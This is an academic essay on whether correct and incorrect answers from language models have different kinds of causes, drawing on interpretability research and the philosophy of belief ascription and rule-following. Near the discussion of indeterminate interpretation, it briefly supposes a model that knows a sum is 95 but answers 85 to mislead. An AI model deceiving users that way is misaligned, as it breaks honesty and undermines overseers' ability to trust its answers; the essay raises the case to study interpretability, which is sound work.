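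Arithmetic influenced the model earlier, during training. The engineers trained it on text in which most sums were correct, and the training procedure kept adjustments that improved its predictions of that text. Adjustments that led to 95 after "36 + 59 =" therefore tended to survive. If the text had consistently contained 85 at that point, the same procedure would have favoured 85. The correct sum thus affected training through what people wrote, and people wrote 95 because they or their calculators could add. When engineers train a model further by rewarding correct answers, the correct sum affects training through the answer key, and an error in the key would train the model to give the wrong answer.

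In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske described this as the difference between triggering and structuring causes. A triggering cause sets off an event, and a structuring cause explains why the system is built to respond to that trigger in that way. A fall in temperature triggers a thermostat to switch on the heating, but it switches on the heating rather than the lights because an electrician wired it to the boiler. The prompt triggered Haiku's answer of 95, and training on mostly correct sums was the structuring cause. A full account of that training has to mention arithmetic.

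The asymmetric view is strongest when a model correctly adds thousands of pairs of numbers that never appeared in its training text. The model's answers match the true sums so widely partly because the correct sums in the text follow a rule, and a network that learns the rule will also get new cases right. Scattered, unrelated errors have no similar explanation, but systematic errors do. If many people write that Sydney is Australia's capital, a model may learn that from them just as it learns true things.

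An explanation can also mention a truth without judging whether the answer is correct. If a woman believes it is raining because it is raining and she looked out of the window, her belief is true, but it is explained by the rain and her looking. Truths can explain mistakes too. A model that writes down only the last digit of each column's total gives 85 for 36 + 59 because 6 and 9 make 15 and 3 and 5 make 8. Both sums are correct, and both help explain the wrong answer. Correct and incorrect answers are explained differently only when someone treats "because it's right" as a reason to stop looking for causes.

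### Explaining successes and errors by the task

The psychologist John Anderson used correctness in explanations while still treating correct answers as having causes. In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), he proposed a method called rational analysis, in which a psychologist specifies what a mental process is for, describes the environment in which it works, and makes minimal assumptions about computational limits. The psychologist then derives the best way to behave under these conditions, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two disagree.

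Anderson and Lael Schooler applied this to memory in 1991. They treated memory as a system for keeping available whatever a person is likely to need, and asked how that likelihood changes with time. In newspaper headlines, for example, the chance that a word appears on a given day falls with the time since it last appeared, steeply at first and then more slowly. Human forgetting follows a similar curve. The analysis explains why people remember yesterday's news and forget last year's without needing a separate theory of failures.

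"Best" here means best for an assumed goal in an assumed environment, and the psychologist doesn't have to approve of the goal. Oaksford and Chater's account of the four-card task is a rational analysis in this sense. A well-known weakness of the method is that a psychologist who finds that people's behaviour serves the assumed goal poorly can always look for another goal that it serves well. The method also leaves open what mechanism produces the behaviour.

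McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied similar thinking to language models in *Embers of Autoregression*. They started from the models' training task, predicting the next word of internet text, and worked out where a system shaped by that task should succeed and fail. It should do better when the task it is given is common in such text, when the correct output is likely text, and, to a lesser extent, when the input is likely text.

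One of their tests used simple ciphers, which shift every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding one is mechanical, so the likelihood of the hidden sentence should make no difference to someone who follows the procedure. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the hidden sentence was likely, but only 13% when it was unlikely. It also did better with a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts.

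McCoy and colleagues explain both results by how the model was trained. A model trained to predict text tends to produce likely sentences, which helps when the hidden sentence is likely and hurts when it isn't. This bias probably contributed to both the 51% and the 13%, so an explanation that attributed the 51% only to GPT-4's ability to decode the cipher would be incomplete. When McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, it did much better but still showed the same sensitivity to likely text.

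### Whether right and wrong answers come from different mechanisms

Evidence about training can't show whether right and wrong answers come from the same parts of a network. The question is also too vague, for the reason Freedman gave. Symmetry is trivially true if "same type of cause" means the whole network, since all of a model's answers come from the same weights, and trivially false if it means the exact activations, since different prompts produce different ones. The interesting comparisons are between these extremes, among circuits and features.

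Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a very small network on modular addition and analysed it. In modular addition, the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number, as on a clock. They used 113, so 36 + 59 gives 95 but 80 + 59 gives 26. They trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon answered all of those correctly but got almost all the others wrong. Much later, it became accurate on the others too.

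They worked out the method that the trained network uses. It represents each number *a* as an angle, by way of cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113. It then combines the two numbers through the identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

and its counterpart for sines. Each candidate answer *c* receives a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum. The network does this for a handful of values of *w* and adds up the scores, so that the correct answer stands out clearly from the rest.

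Early in training, the network had not yet learned the trigonometric method and had memorised the pairs it was shown. A correct 95 for one of those pairs therefore came from memory at first and from trigonometry later. The early wrong answers came from the same memorising network when it was given pairs it hadn't stored. In this case correctness is a poor guide to mechanism, since memorising produced both right and wrong answers, and right answers came from two mechanisms.

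These findings also give the asymmetric view some support. The trigonometric method developed gradually, well before the network did well on new pairs. For a while leftover memorisation interfered with it, and when Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the trigonometric part, performance on new pairs improved. So some wrong answers in that period had an extra cause, which interfered with a method that would otherwise have worked.

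Full-sized language models use less tidy methods. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, including Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They found that roughly 1.5% of the units in each layer did most of the arithmetic. Many of these units follow a simple rule of thumb. One might respond when the result lies between 90 and 100, another when the second number is odd, and each slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. The model gives the answer with the highest total score.

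To test this, they switched off the units whose rules applied to a given problem. Accuracy on that problem fell more than when they switched off the same number of units whose rules applied to other problems. On this account, an error needs no additional cause. If too few rules apply to a problem, or they raise the right answer's score too little, a neighbouring number scores higher. This result fits symmetry better than any other work on arithmetic, because a right answer and a near miss differ only in how much the rules raised each number's score.

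Lindsey and colleagues found something similar behind invented facts. When a user asks Haiku a question, features that promote a reply like "I can't answer that" are active by default. Features that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

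The same thing can happen without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave a famous one that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to the model recognising his name, which suppressed the refusal, without having a particular paper of his to recall. The same switch therefore allows both the correct answer about Jordan and the wrong one about Karpathy, but the model retrieves the relevant fact only for Jordan. A supporter of symmetry can point to the shared switch and an opponent to the missing fact, though both would be describing the same circuit.

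Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, separated false answers that draw on what a model has learned about the subject from false answers that don't. A model that said Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he made his career, would be making the first kind of mistake. They found that the model produced such answers through the same recall process as correct ones, with activations that were hard to tell apart. False answers unconnected with the subject left a distinct pattern. If this holds generally, only some errors have a mechanism of their own, and neither Bloor nor Laudan has a principle that covers them all.

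The clearest evidence for asymmetry comes from Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models a series of examples, labelled either correctly or wrongly, followed by a new case to label, and read off the models' provisional answers at each layer. Accuracy in the early layers was about the same either way, and wrong labels lowered it only in later layers. They traced part of this drop to a few attention heads (components that carry information from one place in a text to another) that copied the wrong labels. Removing these heads restored some of the lost accuracy and made little difference when the labels were correct.

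Some parts of a network can matter much more to its errors than to its successes. Halawi and colleagues call these parts "false induction heads", but the false labels were in the examples. A head that copies labels from earlier cases would copy correct labels too, and removing it would then make little difference only because the model already had the right answer. The unequal effect of removing the heads therefore doesn't show that they do a different job when the answer is wrong.

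### Errors in judging and checking

Models also make mistakes when they judge reasoning, and these mistakes show fairly clearly that how a model reaches a judgment can be described separately from whether the judgment is correct. Like people, language models are more inclined to call an argument valid if its conclusion is believable. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the reason in the models' activations. They looked at directions, which are patterns of increases and decreases across the activations that researchers can add or remove. One direction separated arguments the model treats as valid from those it treats as invalid, and another separated plausible statements from implausible ones. The two directions were closely aligned.

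When Bertolazzi and colleagues added the plausibility direction to a model's activations, its judgements of validity shifted, and adding the validity direction shifted its judgements of plausibility. Models whose plausibility and validity directions were more closely aligned showed more of the bias. This explains errors such as rejecting the valid argument that penguins fly because all birds do. It also implies that plausibility contributes to some correct verdicts, as when a model accepts a valid argument with a believable conclusion. An investigator who examined only the errors would underestimate how widely the bias operates, because it doesn't lower the score when it favours the correct answer.

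In *The Validation Gap* (2025), Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues studied why models that can add often fail to notice a wrong sum. They identified the circuits that four small language models use to detect errors in short worked solutions. These circuits relied heavily on attention heads that check whether the numbers in a solution match each other. Such a head can catch "36 + 59 = 85, so the answer is 95", where the two results differ, but is of little use with "36 + 59 = 85, so the answer is 85", where they match. The models did most of their checking in the middle layers, before the later layers had finished computing the sum, so the correct total was not yet available to compare with the written one.

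This result supports symmetry. A model that approves a correct solution because its numbers match does the same thing when it approves a wrong solution whose numbers match, so its correct approval is not evidence that it checked the addition. Larger models may well check solutions differently, and a model that writes out its reasoning can redo the addition in words before judging the solution.

### What would decide between the two views

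Most of these comparisons don't separate correctness from familiarity and difficulty. Models tend to answer familiar, easy questions correctly and obscure, hard ones incorrectly. If researchers find different circuits behind right and wrong answers, the difference may be due to familiarity, and a correct answer to an obscure question might use the same circuit as the errors. They would need to compare right and wrong answers to questions that are equally familiar and equally hard. Better still, they could ask a model the same question many times, with some randomness in its word choice, and compare the runs that produced right answers with those that produced wrong ones.

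Researchers who sort answers into right and wrong before they look inside the model will find whatever best separates the two groups, even if it played no part in producing the answers. They could instead group answers by mechanism, without using the answer key, and confirm the groups by intervention. Switching off a supposed mechanism should change the answers in its group and leave the others mostly unchanged. Only then would they check how many answers in each group were right. Symmetry, understood as a claim about circuits, predicts that most groups will contain both right and wrong answers, whereas the asymmetric view predicts that errors will collect in separate groups, even among questions of equal difficulty.

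The second outcome would refute symmetry at the level of circuits, but it would support Laudan's view less than it seems to. Researchers would have found one mechanism behind the right answers and another behind the wrong ones, but they would still explain each answer by the mechanism that produced it. Correctness itself would explain the right answers only if they needed no mechanism at all.

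## The view that no one can ascribe beliefs without presuming rationality

Several philosophers of mind and language hold that nobody can work out what a person believes without presuming that the person is mostly right and mostly reasonable. On their view, judgements of correctness come in when someone identifies a belief, before anyone tries to explain it. Both sides of the dispute over symmetry start from beliefs that someone has already identified. A sociologist who asks why geologists rejected continental drift, for example, already knows that they rejected it.

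### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by saying "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting whether people agree. Quine thought that a translation is probably wrong if it implies that the speakers accept obvious absurdities. Philosophers call this rule of thumb the principle of charity.

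Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, turned the rule of thumb into a requirement. His interpreter begins with the sentences a speaker accepts as true and the circumstances in which the speaker accepts them. The interpreter can often tell that a speaker accepts a sentence without knowing what it means. But acceptance depends on both what the sentence means to the speaker and what the speaker believes. The interpreter knows neither, and cannot work out either one from the acceptance alone.

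Suppose a speaker accepts the sentence "Pluv" whenever it is raining and rejects it whenever it is dry. "Pluv" might mean that it is raining, in which case the speaker can tell when it is, or that it is dry, in which case the speaker is always wrong about the weather. Both interpretations fit every observation, and more observations of the same kind would not decide between them. The interpreter can choose the first only by assuming that the speaker is usually right about whether it is raining.

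Davidson's interpreter makes that assumption throughout. The interpreter first takes each sentence to be true under the conditions that the interpreter believes hold when the speaker accepts it. The sentences must also fit together, because speakers build them from a limited stock of words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of an interpreter who takes the German word "Schnee" to mean grass and will struggle to make sense of German speakers who point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee". Finally, the interpreter revises the first attempt to allow for mistakes that are easy to explain.

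People interpret speakers of their own language charitably too. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails by and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently rather than being mistaken about the mast. Davidson concluded that charity "is forced on us", because an interpreter who didn't take a speaker to be right about most things could not identify any of the speaker's beliefs, including false ones.

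### Lewis's Karl and Dennett's intentional stance

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter much more information. He supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles in his body, and asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He was asking what makes it true that Karl has certain beliefs, not proposing a practical method for discovering them.

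Lewis listed six constraints on a correct answer, including a version of charity. Another is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what his body does. If his arm goes up, for example, they should make raising it a good idea. A third is that Karl and the people he talks to generally try to speak truthfully. The other three concern the structure of his language and how his words express his beliefs. Lewis thought Davidson relied too heavily on speech. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from all his behaviour and the evidence he has encountered, and then the meanings of his words.

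Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), was more interested in prediction. Someone playing against a chess computer can't calculate its next move from its circuits, but they can often predict it by treating the computer as a rational player that wants to win and knows the position. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. The predictor works out what beliefs and desires the system ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act on them. In his view, to have beliefs is simply to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts.

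### Logging the thoughts of an AI system

Nobody has a complete physical description of a person, but researchers can record nearly everything a neural network computes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore regards Lewis's problem as a practical research project for AI systems. Researchers would start from a system's computations and relevant facts about its surroundings, and work out its propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case.

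He argues that finding the concepts active in a network is not enough. A system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Finding a whole proposition is not enough either, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war.

Chalmers calls the long-term aim thought logging. A thought log would list a system's most important attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A fuller version would also show which attitudes led to which others. It would characterise a belief system, in this report's sense, without recording whether the judgements are right.

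Chalmers does rely on one norm. He expects any system with beliefs and desires to act, at least roughly, in ways that it believes will bring about what it wants, and he thinks this is plausibly part of what believing and desiring are. This presumption is much weaker than Davidson's, because a system full of false beliefs can satisfy it. If the chess program is wrong about the queen move and plays it, it still acts as the principle leads us to expect. Chalmers takes a model's consistent wrong answer to suggest a false belief, but if the answer changes with the wording of the question, he doubts that the model has a stable belief on the matter.

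### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) ask what a pattern of activations must be like to count as a belief. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't work on it. An economist can find out which of two events someone thinks is more likely by offering them a dollar if the one they pick happens. A language model can't collect the dollar, and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each of which a representation can satisfy to varying degrees.

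| Criterion | What it requires | Main reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs | True beliefs should help explain the model's success |
| Coherence | It treats "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as opposites, and rewordings of a sentence alike | Otherwise nobody could say what the model believes |
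| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way for cities, numbers or people | They can then apply it to questions they haven't tested |
| Use | The model draws on it in deciding what to output | Beliefs guide action |

Accuracy is the only criterion that requires knowing the correct answers. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it by arguing that one reason to attribute beliefs to a model is that its true beliefs would help explain why it performs so well. If an internal state tracked the truth badly and its errors made no difference to performance, they see no point in calling it a belief.

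They acknowledge that this criterion is closely related to the principle of charity in Davidson and Lewis. Someone interpreting a foreign speaker starts with whether it is raining or there are chairs in the room, and leaves monetary policy until later. Similarly, they would test a model on settled facts it can be expected to know. They describe true beliefs as a starting point. Once researchers can reliably read a model's beliefs, they can look for false ones.

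One could instead require only that the model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that this may be more appealing philosophically, because engineers control what a model reads and could trick it into having terrible beliefs. They reject it for practical reasons: it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the good text on the internet, and true beliefs explain success better than merely reasonable ones.

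Neither reason shows that beliefs have to be mostly true. The first is about what researchers can easily test. The second applies only to a model's successes, and a reasonable false belief may explain a failure. If the training text consistently named Sydney as Australia's capital, the belief that Sydney is the capital would explain many of the model's wrong answers. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that reasonableness may be the better criterion for models trained on specially selected text. They also rely on it more generally than they admit. They test accuracy only on questions where the model should have true beliefs given its training, and choosing those questions means judging what it would be reasonable for the model to believe.

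### Whether belief needs a standard of rationality

Bryan Wilder, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a 2026 essay that ascribing beliefs to a model is useful only relative to some normative standard. He reasoned that an interpreter can make sense of any behaviour by ascribing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. A model that gives 85 for 36 + 59 might believe that "59" stands for the number 49, or that it is polite to subtract ten from every total. Unless such interpretations are excluded, we can't predict anything from the claim that the model has beliefs. Wilder would exclude them by comparing the model with a rational agent in the same circumstances.

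Wilder and his student Khurram Yamin tried this on simple decisions in which an agent doesn't know some fact and has to choose from a short list of actions. If a belief sums up everything the agent knows about the fact, the fact should affect the agent's choices only through the belief. For example, if a model assigns each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of having an infection, it should recommend treatment no more often for those who have the infection than for those who don't. If it does, it is using information that the 30% leaves out. Wilder reports that strong models come close to passing such tests.

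Researchers need to know which patients are infected to run such a test, but they don't use this to grade the model's judgements. A model could give a 30% probability of infection when 60% of the patients were infected and still pass. The standard is a pattern that beliefs and actions should form together, much like the rules by which an observer recognises a game of chess. Elqayam and Evans could accept the standard as a description, since they accepted using probability theory to describe people's thinking as long as nobody used it to grade that thinking.

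### What charity leaves open about a single belief

Davidson's presumption of rationality applies to a speaker's beliefs as a whole and doesn't determine whether any particular belief is true. Suppose someone writes 36 ⊕ 59 = 85 and 47 ⊕ 38 = 75, where ⊕ is a symbol they invented. If ⊕ means addition, both statements are false. If it means "add each column and keep only the last digit", both are true, and an interpreter who had seen nothing else would have to prefer that meaning. But suppose the writer then uses ⊕ when combining two flocks of sheep, counts 95 animals and crosses out the 85. Taking ⊕ to mean addition now makes better sense of the writer's behavior as a whole, so the presumption of rationality leads the interpreter to count both original statements as mistakes.

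Chalmers describes a similar case in which Meng and colleagues (2022) altered a language model's internal numbers so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. It is natural to ascribe a false belief to the model because its other answers, such as those about flights and cities, still make sense. But when later researchers gave the altered model the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. This missing connection, rather than the falsity of the belief, is a reason to doubt that the model had the belief at all.

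Charity is also less demanding than it sounds because interpreters have only their own opinions to go by. An ancient astronomer who believed that the earth stands still would have interpreted a colleague's remarks on the subject as true, and would have understood them perfectly well because the two agreed. *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality* (Henderson, 1987) limits charity further, to preparing a first rough translation. Once interpreters have one, they can find in the ordinary way that people are irrational.

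In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn (1986) denies that charity is needed even as a starting point. He argues that if nobody could have mostly false beliefs, the sceptic's worry that we are wrong about the whole external world could not arise, and it plainly does. Davidson came to welcome this consequence as an answer to the sceptic. But engineers could create something close to the sceptic's scenario by training a model on a large body of consistent falsehoods. If the model's answers were consistent with each other and followed from its training data, it would be strange to say that it had no beliefs merely because its answers were false.

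### Predicting a subject's mistakes

Richard Grandy proposed a different principle, the principle of humanity, in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). It holds that interpreters should ascribe beliefs that are connected with one another, with the subject's desires and with the world in the way that their own are. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." Paul can see a man drinking from a martini glass, but the glass contains water and the man is not a philosopher. The only person drinking a martini is a philosopher who is out of sight in the garden. An interpreter who wanted to make Paul's remark true would say that he meant the man in the garden. An interpreter following Grandy's principle would consider what Paul could see and say that he meant the man in front of him and was wrong.

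Lewis's version of charity is close to this. He thought it uncharitable to ascribe our own beliefs to Karl when Karl has had no reason to share them, and said we should ascribe to him the errors we would have made with his evidence and training. More exactly, some common method of learning from experience should lead roughly to our beliefs given our evidence and to Karl's given his. He added that the match can only be approximate, because training may also change how a person learns.

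This brings interpretation close to the symmetry principle. On Lewis's proposal, the same method produces the interpreter's true beliefs and Karl's false ones, and only the evidence differs. We would expect the ancient astronomer, who felt no motion and had no telescope, to believe that the earth was motionless. An interpreter still needs a norm for what it is reasonable to conclude from given evidence, but doesn't need to judge whether the conclusion is true.

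When we interpret other people, we can often rely on imagining what mistakes we would have made, but interpreting a language model requires knowledge of how it learns. GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers much better when the hidden sentence was a likely one, a gap that no human who could decode the cipher would show. McCoy and colleagues predicted this weakness from the model's training task.

### How much irrationality interpretation can bear

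People are far from perfectly rational, so a principle that required perfect rationality would imply that nobody has beliefs. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak showed how far out of reach perfection is. One way to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent is to go through every combination of true and false among them, and each extra belief doubles the number of combinations. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one combination in the time light takes to cross a proton, and it would still need longer than the age of the universe to check 138 logically independent beliefs. He concluded that a believer must draw some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences available to it.

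Elliott (2023) argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis held a similar view and that Lewis's critics have often missed it. Lewis used the mathematics of ideally rational choice as a convenient approximation, but he thought having beliefs required only near-enough rationality, which leaves plenty of room for error.

In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stephen Stich argued that we can interpret people to the extent that their thinking resembles our own, faults included. We easily understand a gambler who thinks that black is due, because most of us have been tempted to think the same way. If Stich is right, interpreters compare others with themselves and don't have to judge anyone's reasoning good. His view also implies that a machine could reason impeccably and still baffle us if its way of reasoning were unfamiliar enough.

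In 1981 Stich and Dennett disagreed over a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass and gives 11 cents change from a quarter instead of 13. Stich considered this an ordinary case of false belief. Dennett replied that no set of beliefs and desires makes complete sense of the mistake, and that explaining it requires describing what happened in the boy's brain. Like Laudan, he gives errors a special kind of explanation. But the boy's brain would also have been at work if he had given the right change, so even on Dennett's view both cases can be explained at that level. The cases differ only in whether beliefs and desires also explain what the boy did.

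In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later allowed that Karl might have a belief that makes little sense of his own behaviour, provided that the same state makes sense of most people's. He compares this to a defective calculator. In mass-produced calculators of its kind, a certain physical state amounts to having a particular number in memory. In the defective one, that state no longer has its usual effects, but Lewis says the machine still has the number in memory when it is in that state, because this is how we interpret machines of its kind. Theories that base content on function develop this idea further and depend less on an interpreter.

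### When several interpretations fit equally well

Even a perfectly rational subject might not have a single correct interpretation. Quine pointed out that "Gavagai" could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", since wherever one is present, so is the other. Different combinations of beliefs and desires can also explain the same action. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a machine because the machine may be overheating, and the shutdown loses 1 unit of value. The agent might think there is a 30% chance of damage that would lose 10 units, or a 60% chance of damage that would lose 5. The expected loss from leaving the machine on is 3 units in both cases, so either would explain the shutdown.

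Seeing how the agent responds to new evidence would rule out some of these combinations. But according to Elliott, Lewis believed that very different sets of beliefs and desires could fit even a complete account of how a subject would act given any evidence. He relied on principles of humanity to choose between them, for instance by ruling out a basic craving for a saucer of mud. In 1974 he said that a proof that two quite different interpretations perfectly satisfied all the known constraints would show only that some constraints were still missing. He called this a credo, and he had no argument that the missing constraints exist.

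*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, applies the problem to thought logging. If several incompatible sets of attitudes make equally good sense of a system's behaviour and internal organisation, there is no unique log to recover, and what the log contains will depend partly on choices the researchers made beforehand. It concludes that researchers must either find stricter constraints or give up the idea that the best interpretation determines a system's beliefs.

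Some of this indeterminacy would be harmless. Lewis compared ascribing beliefs to measuring temperature, where 30 degrees Celsius and 86 degrees Fahrenheit describe the same state. Two logs that differed only in this way would support the same predictions. Other differences matter a great deal. When a model gives 85 for 36 + 59, it may believe the sum is 85 and be answering honestly, or it may believe the sum is 95 and be trying to mislead. Presuming that the model is right about arithmetic favours the second interpretation, while Lewis's presumption of truthfulness favours the first.

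Researchers can look for further evidence, such as which number the model relies on when another task depends on the sum. If both interpretations passed every such test, Lewis's postscripts suggest keeping only what they agree on. The log would then record that the model answered 85, but not whether it believed the answer.

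## The view that a mechanism's function sets the standard, whatever the observer thinks

A heart that pumps too little blood is failing, whether or not a doctor ever examines it. Most people would say this is because hearts are for pumping blood, and some philosophers of mind explain mistakes in computation and representation the same way. If part of a network is an adder, or one of its states represents Paris, either can be in error. On this view, the standard comes from the system's history or from the job the part does within the larger system, and researchers have to discover it.

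People who hold this view agree with Davidson that nobody can describe a system as adding or believing without some standard of correctness. They also agree with Elqayam and Evans that the person describing the system needn't endorse that standard.

### Adding badly or computing something else

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke showed how hard such a standard is to find. Imagine that you have never added a number as large as 57. You work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

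*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. If you meant quus, the answer that agrees with your past use of the word is 5, and 125 is a mistake. Kripke admits that the suggestion that you meant quus is wild, but it is hard to name the fact about you that makes it false. The sceptic raises this difficulty without questioning arithmetic or your memory.

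An obvious candidate is your disposition to answer 125 when asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives three problems with this reply. First, some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, so nobody has a disposition to add them, and a function like quus could differ from addition for those numbers. Second, people are also disposed to make mistakes. Third, a disposition concerns what you would answer, whereas what you mean by "plus" is supposed to settle what you should answer.

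The problem about mistakes matters most for networks. The encyclopedia illustrates it with Smith, who regularly fails to carry when adding and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith adds badly, but if dispositions determined what Smith means by "plus", Smith would mean a function without carrying, and 28 would be correct.

A small network could behave in the same way. Suppose it accepts any two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and always keeps only the last digit of each column's total, so it gives 85 for 36 + 59. There are only 10,000 possible pairs, so we can list every output, and the problem about very long numbers disappears. The output equals the sum whenever neither column reaches 10. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 55 add up to 9 or less, so the output equals the sum for 55 × 55 = 3,025 pairs of numbers. The network is therefore right about 30% of the time as an adder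 and always right as a device for applying the column rule. Both descriptions fit the complete list, so we can't use the outputs to decide between them.

Lewis thought that some functions are more natural candidates for what a person means than others, and that quus is a poor one because it involves doing something different once the numbers get big. This may rule out quus, but the column rule involves no such change and is if anything simpler than addition, so our network would be flawless by the same standard.

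Researchers looking inside the network might find a part that responds whenever a column reaches 10, and see that its signal gets lost before the output. This looks like an adder with a broken carry only if the part is there to signal a carry. Kripke made a similar point about machines, whose wires can melt and whose gears can slip. He argued that we can't say which of a machine's movements are malfunctions without consulting the program its designer intended. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Berger, 2012) presents this as an attack on functionalism, the theory that a state's causal role makes it the mental state it is. Functionalists usually assume that a physical machine can embody an abstract program.

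Engineers don't write an addition program for a language model, so there is no intended program to consult. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, tested models that had learned to add numbers up to a certain length. The models were almost always right within that length, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. Barman and colleagues think a system that had acquired the rule would decline more gradually. The collapse is reasonable evidence about the procedure the models use, but it leaves Kripke's question open, because a model that fails on long numbers might be an adder that breaks down or might perfectly compute something like quus.

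In another experiment, they supplied a standard in the prompt by giving models a step-by-step rule for addition and asking them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but carried out the steps correctly in only 24 of those 90. Because the prompt specified each step, we can call the other 66 attempts faulty applications of the rule even though the sums were correct.

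### Three places to look for a standard

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander base the standard on the history of selection. They define a part's function as whatever earlier parts of its kind did that led natural selection to preserve them. Hearts make noise as well as pump blood, but animals didn't survive because of the noise. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes the same idea applied to representations, whose content depends on how they support a function under the normal conditions in which it evolved.

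*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) acknowledges that a mechanism's history doesn't always settle what it represents. The standard example is a frog that snaps at a passing lead pellet. Millikan and Neander agree about how frogs evolved but disagree about whether this one has made a mistake. Millikan would say that the frog's visual state represents food, so it is wrong about the pellet, while Neander would say that it represents something small, dark and moving, so it is right.

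For a network, training could take the place of evolution. A part's function would then be whatever it did that improved the network's output during training. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) concedes that training may not be selection in the relevant sense, but points out that on some prominent theories, including Nicholas Shea's, learning is enough to give a part a function. Suppose engineers trained our column network on correct sums but stopped before it learned to carry. The network would be a poor adder, yet none of its parts need be malfunctioning, because training never preserved any part for carrying.

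The best-known objection to the historical view comes from Davidson, who imagined a creature, Swampman, that arises by a freak accident and matches a living person molecule for molecule. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on this view its states have no functions and represent nothing. Shea accepts that a new Swampman would not immediately have settled contents. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce exactly the numbers in our column network, the copy would also give 85 for 36 + 59, by the same steps, but on the historical view only the trained network would be in error. So even if history sets the standard, it doesn't help explain how either network arrives at 85 when someone enters the sum.

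Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) defines a part's function without referring to its history, as its contribution to some capacity of the whole system that we want to explain. On this definition, the parts of the random network have functions too. But the definition has trouble accounting for failure, because a part that contributes nothing has no function to fail at. Researchers can say that a part fails on a particular prompt if it supplies the right last digit on most prompts, but they can't say that any part fails at carrying in a network that never carries.

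David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) suggests a third source. Marr distinguished three levels of understanding an information-processing system. The computational level specifies what function the system computes and why that function suits its task. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level describes the physical parts that carry them out. The function specified at the computational level sets the standard for the steps and the parts.

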